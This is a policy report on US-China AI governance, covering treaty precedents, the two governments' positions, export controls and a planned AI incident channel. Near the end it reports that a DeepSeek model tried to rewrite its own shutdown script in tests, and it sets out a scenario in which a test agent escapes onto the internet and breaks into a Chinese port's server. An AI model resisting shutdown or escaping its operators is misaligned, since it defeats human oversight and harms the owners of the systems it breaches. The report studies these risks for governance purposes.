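Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are coolants that replaced gases harmful to the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2009 two small island states, Micronesia and Mauritius, proposed phasing them down under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. The United States soon backed the idea, but China, India and others blocked formal talks. In June 2013 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to work on HFCs through the protocol, which removed the most important objection and unblocked the island states' proposal.

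The talks took three more years, partly because India wanted more time. The protocol's parties adopted the resulting Kigali Amendment in October 2016. Rich countries had to start cutting their HFC use in 2019, China and most other developing countries had to freeze theirs in 2024, and India and several other hot countries have until 2028. An existing fund pays developing countries' extra costs. From 2033, parties may not trade HFCs with countries that have not ratified the amendment.

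More than 160 parties have ratified the amendment, including the United States and China. The US Senate approved it in 2022 by 69 votes to 27, two years after Congress passed a domestic law to cut HFCs. American chemical companies supported the amendment and the law because they had substitutes to sell.

### Climate

The Copenhagen climate conference of December 2009 shows how a deal among large states can fail. On the last day, President Obama settled the key points with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. When the text reached the full conference, several countries that had not taken part in those talks, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Sudan, objected to its content and to how it was negotiated. The conference worked by consensus, so it could only "take note" of the accord. About 140 countries later associated themselves with it, and a conference in Cancún adopted most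 of its substance a year later.

In November 2014 Obama and Xi announced their next climate targets together. The United States would cut emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. They also agreed that each country's responsibilities would depend partly on its "national circumstances", which softened the old division between rich countries with duties and poor countries without them. Negotiators put nearly the same wording into the Paris Agreement of December 2015. Copenhagen and Paris both relied on pledges that each country chose for itself, so much of the difference between their outcomes came from timing. Other governments had a year to react to the 2014 announcement and add their own demands, compared with a few hours in 2009.

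The United States and China also helped the Paris Agreement take effect quickly. It needed ratification by countries with 55% of world emissions, and the two accounted for about 38% when they joined together in September 2016. But Obama had joined without a Senate vote, and Donald Trump has since withdrawn the United States twice. No other country left the first time, so the agreement has outlasted the deal that made it possible, though countries are under less pressure to meet their targets. Christie, in *Basel Under Siege*, asks whether the United States will abandon international banking rules next.

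### Treaties without the great powers

Countries can also create an international rule without starting from a two-power deal. In 1996 Canada, frustrated with disarmament talks that required consensus, invited willing governments to write a ban on anti-personnel landmines within a year. Their conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so no single country could veto it. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the ban, without the United States, Russia or China. Many members destroyed their stockpiles, and the legal trade in mines almost ended. But Russia has laid mines on a large scale in Ukraine, and Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty because they fear a Russian attack.

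Supporters of nuclear disarmament tried the same method with a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which took effect in 2021. It has about 75 parties, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined, so it has not eliminated any warheads. The landmine ban achieved more because many of its members had mines to give up. A ban on certain uses of AI could work like the landmine ban, since every government can forbid its own police or army to use a system. A treaty on frontier training without the United States and China would be more like the nuclear ban.

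### How AI compares

The four rules that spread share several features.

| Rule | What others can measure | What other countries received | Where states adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Nuclear material at declared sites | Civil technology and a promise of disarmament talks | UN General Assembly, after talks in Geneva |
| Basel I | Capital as a share of weighted assets | A reputation for safe banks | Basel Committee |
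| Kigali Amendment | Tonnes of gas made and traded | Money and later deadlines | Montreal Protocol |
| Paris Agreement | National emissions | Freedom to set their own targets, and climate finance | UN climate convention |

Only some of the conduct that an AI agreement would need to cover can be measured. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre and estimate the computing power used in a training run, but neither figure shows how dangerous the resulting model is. Banking supervisors had a similar difficulty after they began letting banks use their own models to calculate some risks in the late 1990s. The Bank for International Settlements' *History of the Basel Committee* recounts that many people lost faith in banks' reported capital ratios during the 2008 crisis, and that the committee found worrying variation in how banks calculated them. In 2017 the committee limited how far a bank's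 own models could lower its capital requirement. AI companies that set their own danger thresholds and run their own tests, as under the Seoul commitments, risk the same problems.

The United States and China can offer other countries benefits such as chips, models and early warnings of dangerous incidents, but so far they mostly use these to compete for partners. A joint offer of better access to both powers' technology for countries that adopt a safety standard would resemble the nuclear bargain, but each power would have to give up some of its advantage in that competition.

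AI also lacks a forum like the ones that adopted the earlier rules. In 1967, the superpowers jointly chaired the committee that received their drafts. Today, the United Nations and ISO include both powers, but neither has experience setting limits on frontier models. The network of testing institutes has some of the expertise but does not include China, and China's new World AI Cooperation Organization does not include the United States.

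The weakest point of an AI deal, at least on the American side, is whether domestic support would last. The Kigali Amendment had a law and an industry behind it, while the American commitment to the Paris Agreement depended on who was president. An AI deal announced by two leaders would start out more like Paris. American developers might support a standard that also bound their Chinese rivals, much as American banks wanted Japanese banks bound, but a limit on training gives them no substitute product to sell.

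### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Leaders of AI companies, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, have pointed to the IAEA as a model for AI. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) rejects the idea because nuclear technology and AI are so different.

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) sets out three such differences. AI has uses in almost every sector, whereas the most politically important use of nuclear technology is in weapons. Bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which governments can keep from others, but AI has no equivalent because chips get smuggled, competitors will learn to make them, and software can be copied without limit. Finally, a country either has the bomb or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. The article therefore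 proposes models such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common rules for a technology that everyone uses.

The point about materials is the most damaging, because the nuclear system works largely by controlling who can buy them. Still, the two powers have most of the world's AI computing power for now, and a rule can target only the largest training runs. The claim that AI is not a weapon is less convincing now that a freely available Chinese model can turn published security fixes into working attacks on a browser. According to the article itself, superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead, which would make AI's strategic value more like the bomb's.

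Käte Hamburger Kolleg's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* calls it too simple to say that Hiroshima and Nagasaki convinced world leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the bombings, when both superpowers saw an interest in it. If that is right, a disaster caused by AI would not by itself produce an agreement. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (2024) defends a more limited use of the nuclear comparison, as a warning that unrestrained competition spreads unsafe technology faster and as an example of how a treaty can stigmatise certain conduct.

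The climate comparison has a different flaw. Cutting emissions is, in Barrett's terms, a combined effort, so the Paris Agreement remains useful without the United States. Keeping dangerous models out of circulation depends on the weakest participant, so losing either the United States or China would weaken an AI agreement much more than the US absence has weakened Paris.

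## What Washington and Beijing want, and where they conflict

The US government wants other countries to adopt American AI and standards, and it opposes giving any international body authority over the technology. The Chinese government wants a global framework under the United Nations, with more emphasis on development than on safety. Since the spring of 2026, both governments have looked for ways to withhold their countries' most capable models, partly to keep them out of foreign hands.

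### The American position

Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he argued that AI governance must be local, and that focusing on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries. He also complained of "a general atmosphere of fear" in forums such as the UN's dialogue on AI governance.

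Washington still wants to shape international standards. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, from July 2025, aims to spread American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world and to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Its introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reproduces in *Noteworthy* (2025), predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. One place to compete is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency whose groups have published more than 150 AI-related standards, according to Tech Policy Press. Washington may also accept voluntary, non-binding cooperation, which Brookings (2026) infers from the US endorsement of the New Delhi summit's declaration.

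Two months after Kratsios spoke, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, and US domestic policy changed as a result. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on frontier models. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he was concerned that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead.

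The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) covers models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using classified tests. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence. Just Security argues that the president could not have created one without a new law or existing statutory power.

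Ten days later the Commerce Department used its existing export control powers to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, but it also cut off the American public from both models until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited nearly two weeks for approval to release it broadly. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal think tank Center for American Progress, concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only, though it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

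The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but has not published it. Conner (2026) asks in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, it could block much of the joint testing that an international standard would need.

This does not mean that Trump wants slower AI development. In September, a day after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, Trump told reporters that "guardrails" were possible but that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he also expects winning the competition to help with the risks. In the two-country game described earlier, these views correspond to a low *h* and a high *a*, which favours skipping the standard. Congress is divided, and Garekar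 (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thinks major safety legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before a major incident.

### The Chinese position

China published its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) three days after the American plan. Most of the Chinese plan's thirteen points concern the spread of AI, including infrastructure, data, industrial uses and help for developing countries. The tenth point, on safety, covers risk testing, stricter management of riskier systems, information sharing and emergency response. The plan names the UN as the "main channel" for digital governance and supports work on technical standards at the ITU, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It also proposes platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments, through which one country could accept another's test results. This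 is the plan's most useful idea for an international standard, but the plan sets no deadline for it and doesn't require any country to take part.

The two plans also differ in how they treat other countries. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines* finds that the American plan mostly treats partners as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line. China offers them equipment, training and a say in the rules. But Yaqiu Wang (2026) points out in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* that China's framework relies on state control and gives little attention to non-governmental groups. Wang also warns that Chinese models bring the Communist Party's information controls to the countries that adopt them.

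Xi Jinping set out China's current position in Shanghai in July 2026, saying that AI must always remain under human control and calling for measures to "forestall loss of control" (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping*, 2026). Rebecca Arcesati, one of the specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, knows of no earlier case of Xi calling loss of control a risk specific to AI. Xi also wanted a consensus-based global framework "at an early date", with an important role for the UN. His objection to "overstretching" national security was aimed mainly at Washington. Ng and Chan (2026), in *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, treat it as a rebuke over American limits on sharing technology.

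Beijing has not settled how open its own models should be. Xi encouraged open source in the speech, but nine days earlier The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) had reported talks about such restrictions between the authorities and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, explains that the open releases continue because they win users abroad, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and put pressure on expensive American models. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end them, because anyone who used a model to organise a revolt would still have to reach people through a closely monitored internet. Cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for a crackdown. Epoch AI's experiment with GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on Firefox, which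 suggests that such cyberattacks may not be far off.

### Rules for releasing a model

China has more binding rules than the United States, but they mainly govern what AI services show the public. According to China Briefing, it has regulated recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, generative AI and, most recently, human-like chatbots since 2021. Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must register with the authorities, a process known as filing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated the safety standard that supports the filing and the tests that go with it. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

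| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | No federal duty to test. Developers may give the government up to 30 days' access | Filing for public services that can shape opinion, and labels on AI-generated content |
| Who checks | The NSA, with classified cyber tests | The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). App stores check compliance before listing a service |
| After a breach | No penalty in the executive order, but the Commerce Department can impose export controls | The CAC can take the service down, and prosecutors can bring charges over illegal content |
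| Main gaps | Dangers other than cyberattacks, and developers that decline to take part | Weights that a company publishes for download, and dangers unrelated to content |

American states can add their own duties. A 2025 California law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Chinese enforcement can be much harsher. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* reports that the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, faces criminal prosecution over pornographic content the service generated. It also notes that companion chatbots must pass a security assessment when they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users.

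These rules treat the same model very differently. For example, a model might avoid every politically sensitive topic but be able to write working cyberattacks. In the United States, the NSA might classify it as a covered model, and the government could press its developer to delay the release. In China, the model could do well on content tests, and the developer could publish its weights unless officials stepped in informally. A model that criticised the Communist Party but could not hack anything would face obstacles in China but not in the United States.

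China is starting to test AI models for more than content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, expanded its safety benchmark in February 2026. The newsletter AI Safety in China reports that the new version covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Companies register their models for CAICT's tests and receive certificates, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities began building a safety benchmark in July to address problems such as data leaks and false answers. The law has changed less. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a clause on AI, but it creates no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China.

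Some Chinese developers are adding their own rules. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a policy requiring separate approvals for running a model on the company's servers and for releasing its weights. A week earlier, the research group Concordia AI had found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and in 12% with them. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without those safeguards.

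DeepSeek will compare each model it considers releasing openly with the strongest downloadable model and leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Under this kind of comparison, if one developer publishes a dangerous model, the next can argue that its own equally dangerous model adds little risk.

Neither government has a single agency that could carry out a bilateral promise about frontier models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists the NSA and the Commerce, Treasury, Energy and State departments among the American bodies with some role. Beijing also lacks an evaluator with clear authority. Its nearest equivalent to a safety institute, the China AI Safety and Development Association, has influential members, including a former vice foreign minister and China's only winner of the Turing Award,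 the top prize in computing (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Their influence may get a proposal to the right officials, but it does not give the association power to stop a release.

### Where the two positions overlap

ABC News reports that the two governments agreed at their September summit to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The agreement is only about wording and doesn't require either government to do anything differently.

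"Human control" is not much clearer. Xi used the phrase at the White House too, and few American officials would object to it. But as Arcesati explains, "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. AI safety researchers usually use it to mean that an AI system does not escape or act against its operators' wishes. Mandarin also generally uses the same word for safety and security. Both governments could therefore sign a promise to keep AI "safe and controllable", which China could implement by filtering content and the United States by testing AI models' hacking ability.

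The two governments also mean different things by AI sovereignty. To Kratsios, it means that a country owns and uses the best technology available, preferably American, while to Beijing it mainly means that each state sets its own rules. Either way, a government that puts its own authority first will be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into its data centres.

The two governments' interests genuinely overlap where both would have to take the same action and both would benefit. The clearest example is warning each other about an AI system that has escaped or is attacking computers abroad. China's 2025 plan supports information sharing and emergency response, and in September 2026 the United States proposed mutual notification of serious incidents. Either government could pass on a warning without accepting the other's views on human extinction or censorship.

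Standards for AI agents are another case. The United States announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In May, China issued its own guidelines on agents, which DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* attributes to the CAC and two other government bodies. An American company's agent may soon have to deal with a Chinese supplier's agent, and both companies will want to know who is responsible for each agent. Samm Sacks, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, heard speakers in Shanghai ask which technical standards should govern such exchanges.

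There is less evidence of wider agreement. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises an analysis in which a Chinese institute names six areas for cooperation, including models that could help make biological weapons, lethal autonomous weapons and cross-border digital crime, though the institute's list is not an offer from Beijing. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, sees safety as one of the few areas where American and Chinese interests are beginning to overlap. Lu notes that Beijing took safety more seriously as Chinese models approached the frontier, but is unsure whether action will follow.

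### Chips, distillation and military use

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, arguing that the chips would strengthen the Chinese military. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* draws on conversations with people in China's AI industry, who now complain about these controls more than about tariffs. As a goodwill gesture, they most often asked the US to remove Chinese companies from the entity list, its blacklist of foreign firms that need a licence to buy American technology. Washington has kept chip controls out of its AI talks with Beijing. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, calls them the thing that Beijing "has most consistently wanted reopened".

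The large number of smuggled chips in China would complicate any later agreement to limit computing power. Beijing could not declare them to inspectors without exposing the buyers and their suppliers. An agreement based on declared chips might therefore start from an undercount, and each later discovery of undeclared chips would look like cheating.

Washington and Beijing disagree over distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this to American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had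 defended it during talks in July as a standard technique. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The case for American restraint depends partly on how much Chinese developers rely on American outputs. If they rely on them heavily, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, which could catch up but would struggle to pull ahead. The competitive case against a slowdown would then be weaker than Trump suggests. If distillation matters less, Chinese companies could overtake American ones during a slowdown, but a crackdown on distillation would also do less to protect the American lead. It is hard to argue both that China copies most of its progress and that it would pull ahead if American development slowed.

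Military use makes all these disputes harder to settle, because the same chips and often the same models serve civilian and military purposes. It also makes tests harder to share. The NSA collects foreign intelligence, and a classified test of hacking ability may reveal which weaknesses the agency knows about. It is hard to imagine the agency sharing that test with Beijing, or Chinese security services sharing theirs with Washington.

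Some American analysts object to Chinese AI even when it is safe in the ordinary sense. CNAS (2026) argues that cheap open-weight models create dependence on China and give its intelligence services more ways into foreign systems, "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger". If so, a shared safety certificate could harm American interests by helping Chinese models sell abroad.

Export controls add to the mistrust because Washington uses them for both safety and competition. It restricted Mythos and Fable because they could be misused, and it restricts chips to slow China down. To Beijing, both look like ways of denying technology to foreigners. If China limited access to its best models, that would look much the same to Washington.

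### Whether to negotiate

Opponents of a deal have a good precedent in biological weapons. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, while the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme. An AI company could hide a training run or copy a model's weights more easily than a state could hide a weapons factory. A breach might also come to light sooner in the United States, where companies face lawsuits, leaks and a free press, than in China, where regulators answer to the ruling party. An unverified limit on training could therefore restrain only the American side, and a pause would give China time to improve its own chips.

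This is a strong case against limits on training or release that neither side can check, but a much weaker one against an agreement to exchange warnings. If China fails to report an incident, the United States is no worse off than without the agreement. Talks by themselves don't pause the competition either, since Washington has kept its chip controls in place throughout. China also has reasons to doubt American promises, because the US framework is voluntary and secret, and the next president could drop it.

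Those who favour talks point out that an accident in one country can harm the other. The United States cannot patch a Chinese model or switch off a Chinese company's agents, so it needs a contact in Beijing. Rivals can want such a contact without trusting each other. Analysts told ABC News that modest steps could lead to deeper ties. OpenAI has urged governments worldwide to set up secure channels for sharing threats and newly found vulnerabilities.

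A shared danger leads to cooperation only if both governments believe in it. Trump dismisses the most severe warnings, and Asia Society found that Chinese regulators still concentrate on content rather than catastrophic misuse or loss of control. Details of an unpatched vulnerability are also useful to an attacker, so each side would hesitate to share them. These are reasons to start with incidents that have already happened. Neither government has to accept a forecast to act on them, and a warning about them can often leave out the technical details.

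Chinese analysts question whether the United States can ask for trust while it works to hold China back. A rule that froze AI development today would preserve an American lead that export controls helped create. Several people told Asia Society that the controls also make Chinese AI less safe by leaving developers with less computing power for testing.

The claim about testing is doubtful because Asia Society also found that Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority, so they might use extra chips for training rather than testing. And if Parrack is right that a large lead in computing power allows the United States to slow down safely, giving up that lead could make it less likely to do so. The complaint about trust is harder to dismiss, whatever one thinks of the controls, because China will not sign a deal it sees as a way to keep it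 behind.

A trade might get around this. Washington could take a Chinese developer off the entity list if the developer let outside testers examine its models before release, and put it back if the testing stopped. American critics would object that the company gains access to better technology at once, while the United States gets only test results. The trade would therefore have to start with a company whose access to American technology matters little to the Chinese military.

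## The US-China AI dialogue and incident channel

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. The two governments have said very little about how the channel would work. Neither had publicly promised the other that it would test, delay or withhold a model. They reached this point two and a half years after their first official talks.

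### From Geneva to New York

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, the chairs were Yang Tao of the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the White House. The Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", and the Chinese described them in similarly polite terms. But Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest.

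In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi went a little further and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Before the September 2026 talks, Asia Society called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. It covers only the decision itself, so AI could still help detect an incoming attack or recommend a response, and a leader with only minutes to decide might rely heavily on it. The Geneva channel did not continue under the next US president, which Asia Society attributes mainly to who staffed it.

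Donald Trump and Xi revived the idea in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments described the result differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state bad actors" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He added that Beijing wanted to talk about guardrails because the United States was ahead. Five days later, the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue (Xinhua, 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*).

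Neither government has mentioned the protocol in its publications on AI since. Instead, Bessent brought a proposal for a "notification mechanism" to talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. It would cover AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). Chinese state media said only that the two men had discussed issues relating to AI.

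Bessent and He also run the trade negotiations, so the AI dialogue has moved from diplomats to economic officials. They meet often and can reach their presidents quickly, which the Geneva officials could not count on. But either government could hold up work on AI to win concessions on tariffs.

### What the Washington summit agreed

Trump and Xi endorsed the idea at the White House later that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from the White House fact sheet and the Chinese government's statement.

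| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| New channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The passages are so alike that officials probably negotiated a common text, and then each side used its own name for the technology. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence". Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), but the Chinese statement does not use it. Even when Bessent spoke about a superintelligence dialogue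 in November, Shi and Liu's Xinhua report, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026), called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence.

This probably makes little practical difference now, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But researchers use the term more narrowly, and an official who wanted to avoid reporting an accident could say that the model involved was far from superintelligent. A definition of "incident" that lists the events it covers would remove that excuse, whatever each government calls the technology.

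The two texts commit the governments only to exchanging views and creating a channel. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. The summit also produced a plan for a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An AI incident on a warship could fall under either arrangement or both.

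Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". The channel would let either country promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's public summary of the September agreement mentioned neither testing nor human judgment, so both are best read as American hopes for the agenda. Bessent also described the channel as still being set up, seven weeks after the summit.

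### Shenzhen and the November round

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI, but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Some headlines described this as an agreement, but the two leaders had not agreed on any specific guardrail. The remark does show some movement, since Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add any.

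The next day, Bessent made a more specific claim, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to conventional ones. But Bessent described the agreement in two ways. One description covers "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would include a drone's choice of target. The other covers only "major military actions", so a general could approve an operation once and let software choose the targets. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", the word used in Lima.

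Bessent spoke as if a written text existed ("when it says that both sides agree"), but did not quote one. The Chinese account is broader. A headline in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a Caixin commentary on what the dialogue should discuss next, says Xi told Trump that the two countries should keep AI under human control at all times. This statement neither confirms nor contradicts Bessent's account. Until both governments publish the same sentence about military AI, it is safer to treat the agreement as one side's description of a conversation.

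Trump also told the APEC leaders that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Trump's opposition to global regulation is compatible with a bilateral arrangement, because such an arrangement gives no international body any authority.

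It is unclear whether the round of talks due in November took place. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, after the Shenzhen meeting, Caixin's commentary still described the round as set for November. No English-language news outlet seems to have reported a session by early December. Officials may have met quietly, or the governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. If neither is true, both governments have missed the only deadline they set. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

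### How an alert would work

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent on a Friday evening. The agent gets onto the internet, breaks into a server at a Chinese port and stores its working files there, much as OpenAI's agents used a German wiki in the summer. A warning to Beijing would have to go through six steps, and the two governments have publicly settled very little about any of them.

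The port may detect the escape before the developer does, because its security staff would see an intruder connecting from an American address. Under Chinese rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report a serious cyber incident within one hour, so Beijing could know about the intrusion that night. California's law gives frontier developers up to 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and those reports go to the state government, so Washington could be the last to hear about the escape of an American agent. Neither text from the September summit requires companies to report anything to their own governments.

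Officials then have to classify the event. Bessent speaks of "serious" incidents and the September proposal spoke of national security, but the governments have published no threshold. The choice matters a great deal:

- If any unauthorised entry into the other country's computers counts, the port qualifies. So would many trivial cases, and the people reading the alerts might stop taking them seriously.
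- If only damage to critical infrastructure counts, the port may not qualify, because the agent has so far only stored files.
- If the test is whether the developer has lost control, the port qualifies until someone stops the agent, even if it has done no harm.

The last of these suits an early warning best because it does not require anyone to wait for damage, but it depends on the developer admitting that it has lost control.

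The third step is deciding whether to notify. The Treasury leads the talks, but the National Security Agency or the Commerce Department would probably know more about the model, and nobody has said who would make the decision. By sending an alert, the government would admit a fault, show a rival what the model can do, and perhaps help people sue the company. But the port's staff may already have found the intruder, and an unexplained American intrusion at a port looks a lot like preparation for war. A government that thinks the other side will find out anyway has good reason to explain first. If the agent had escaped from an intelligence agency rather than a company, silence would be much more likely.

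The governments have agreed that the channel will be direct, but they have not said whether it will be a telephone line, an email address or a secure data link, who will staff it, or what language it will use. A useful first message need only include the time the agent escaped, the addresses it is using, a statement that nobody ordered the intrusion, and whom to call. The addresses would let the port block the agent and would reveal little about the model or the flaw that the agent exploited.

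Beijing then has to reply, acknowledging the message and deciding whether to believe it, which may be the hardest step. A government could send its own hackers into a port and, once caught, blame a runaway agent. The alert therefore needs to include something the recipient can check, such as a record of the agent's connections that the port can compare with its own logs. A match would show that the sender knows what the intruder did, but not that the intrusion was an accident. To establish that, Beijing would want evidence from the developer's test, which the developer would be reluctant to hand over.

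In the follow-up, the developer would shut the agent down, the port would check for anything left behind, and the two governments would exchange a report on the cause. EconoTimes notes that public statements do not specify what either side should do after an alert. Without an agreed follow-up, the two countries would learn much less from each incident.

Bessent's wording leaves another gap because it covers incidents involving a country's own models. If a criminal gang in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, neither the model's developer nor Beijing would probably know about it. A rule based on who is running the model would work better in this case, but it would also involve governments outside the deal.

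### What the Cold War agreements specified

People have compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, a message from one leader could take half a day to reach the other. The hotline carried teleprinter messages, not voice calls, so each side had time to translate and think. The agreement required each government to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but did not specify which events called for a message.

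One of the first serious uses of the Washington-Moscow hotline resembles an alert about an AI incident. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Moscow why they were flying, so that the Soviets would not mistake them for an attack.

Two later agreements were more precise. The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear explosion and a risk of war. The country that owns the weapon must also try to make it harmless. The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union acknowledged only after a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days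 later. The United States and China are both parties.

| | What triggers a message | How soon | What it must contain | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 hotline | An emergency, undefined | No deadline | Anything | Staffed terminals in both capitals |
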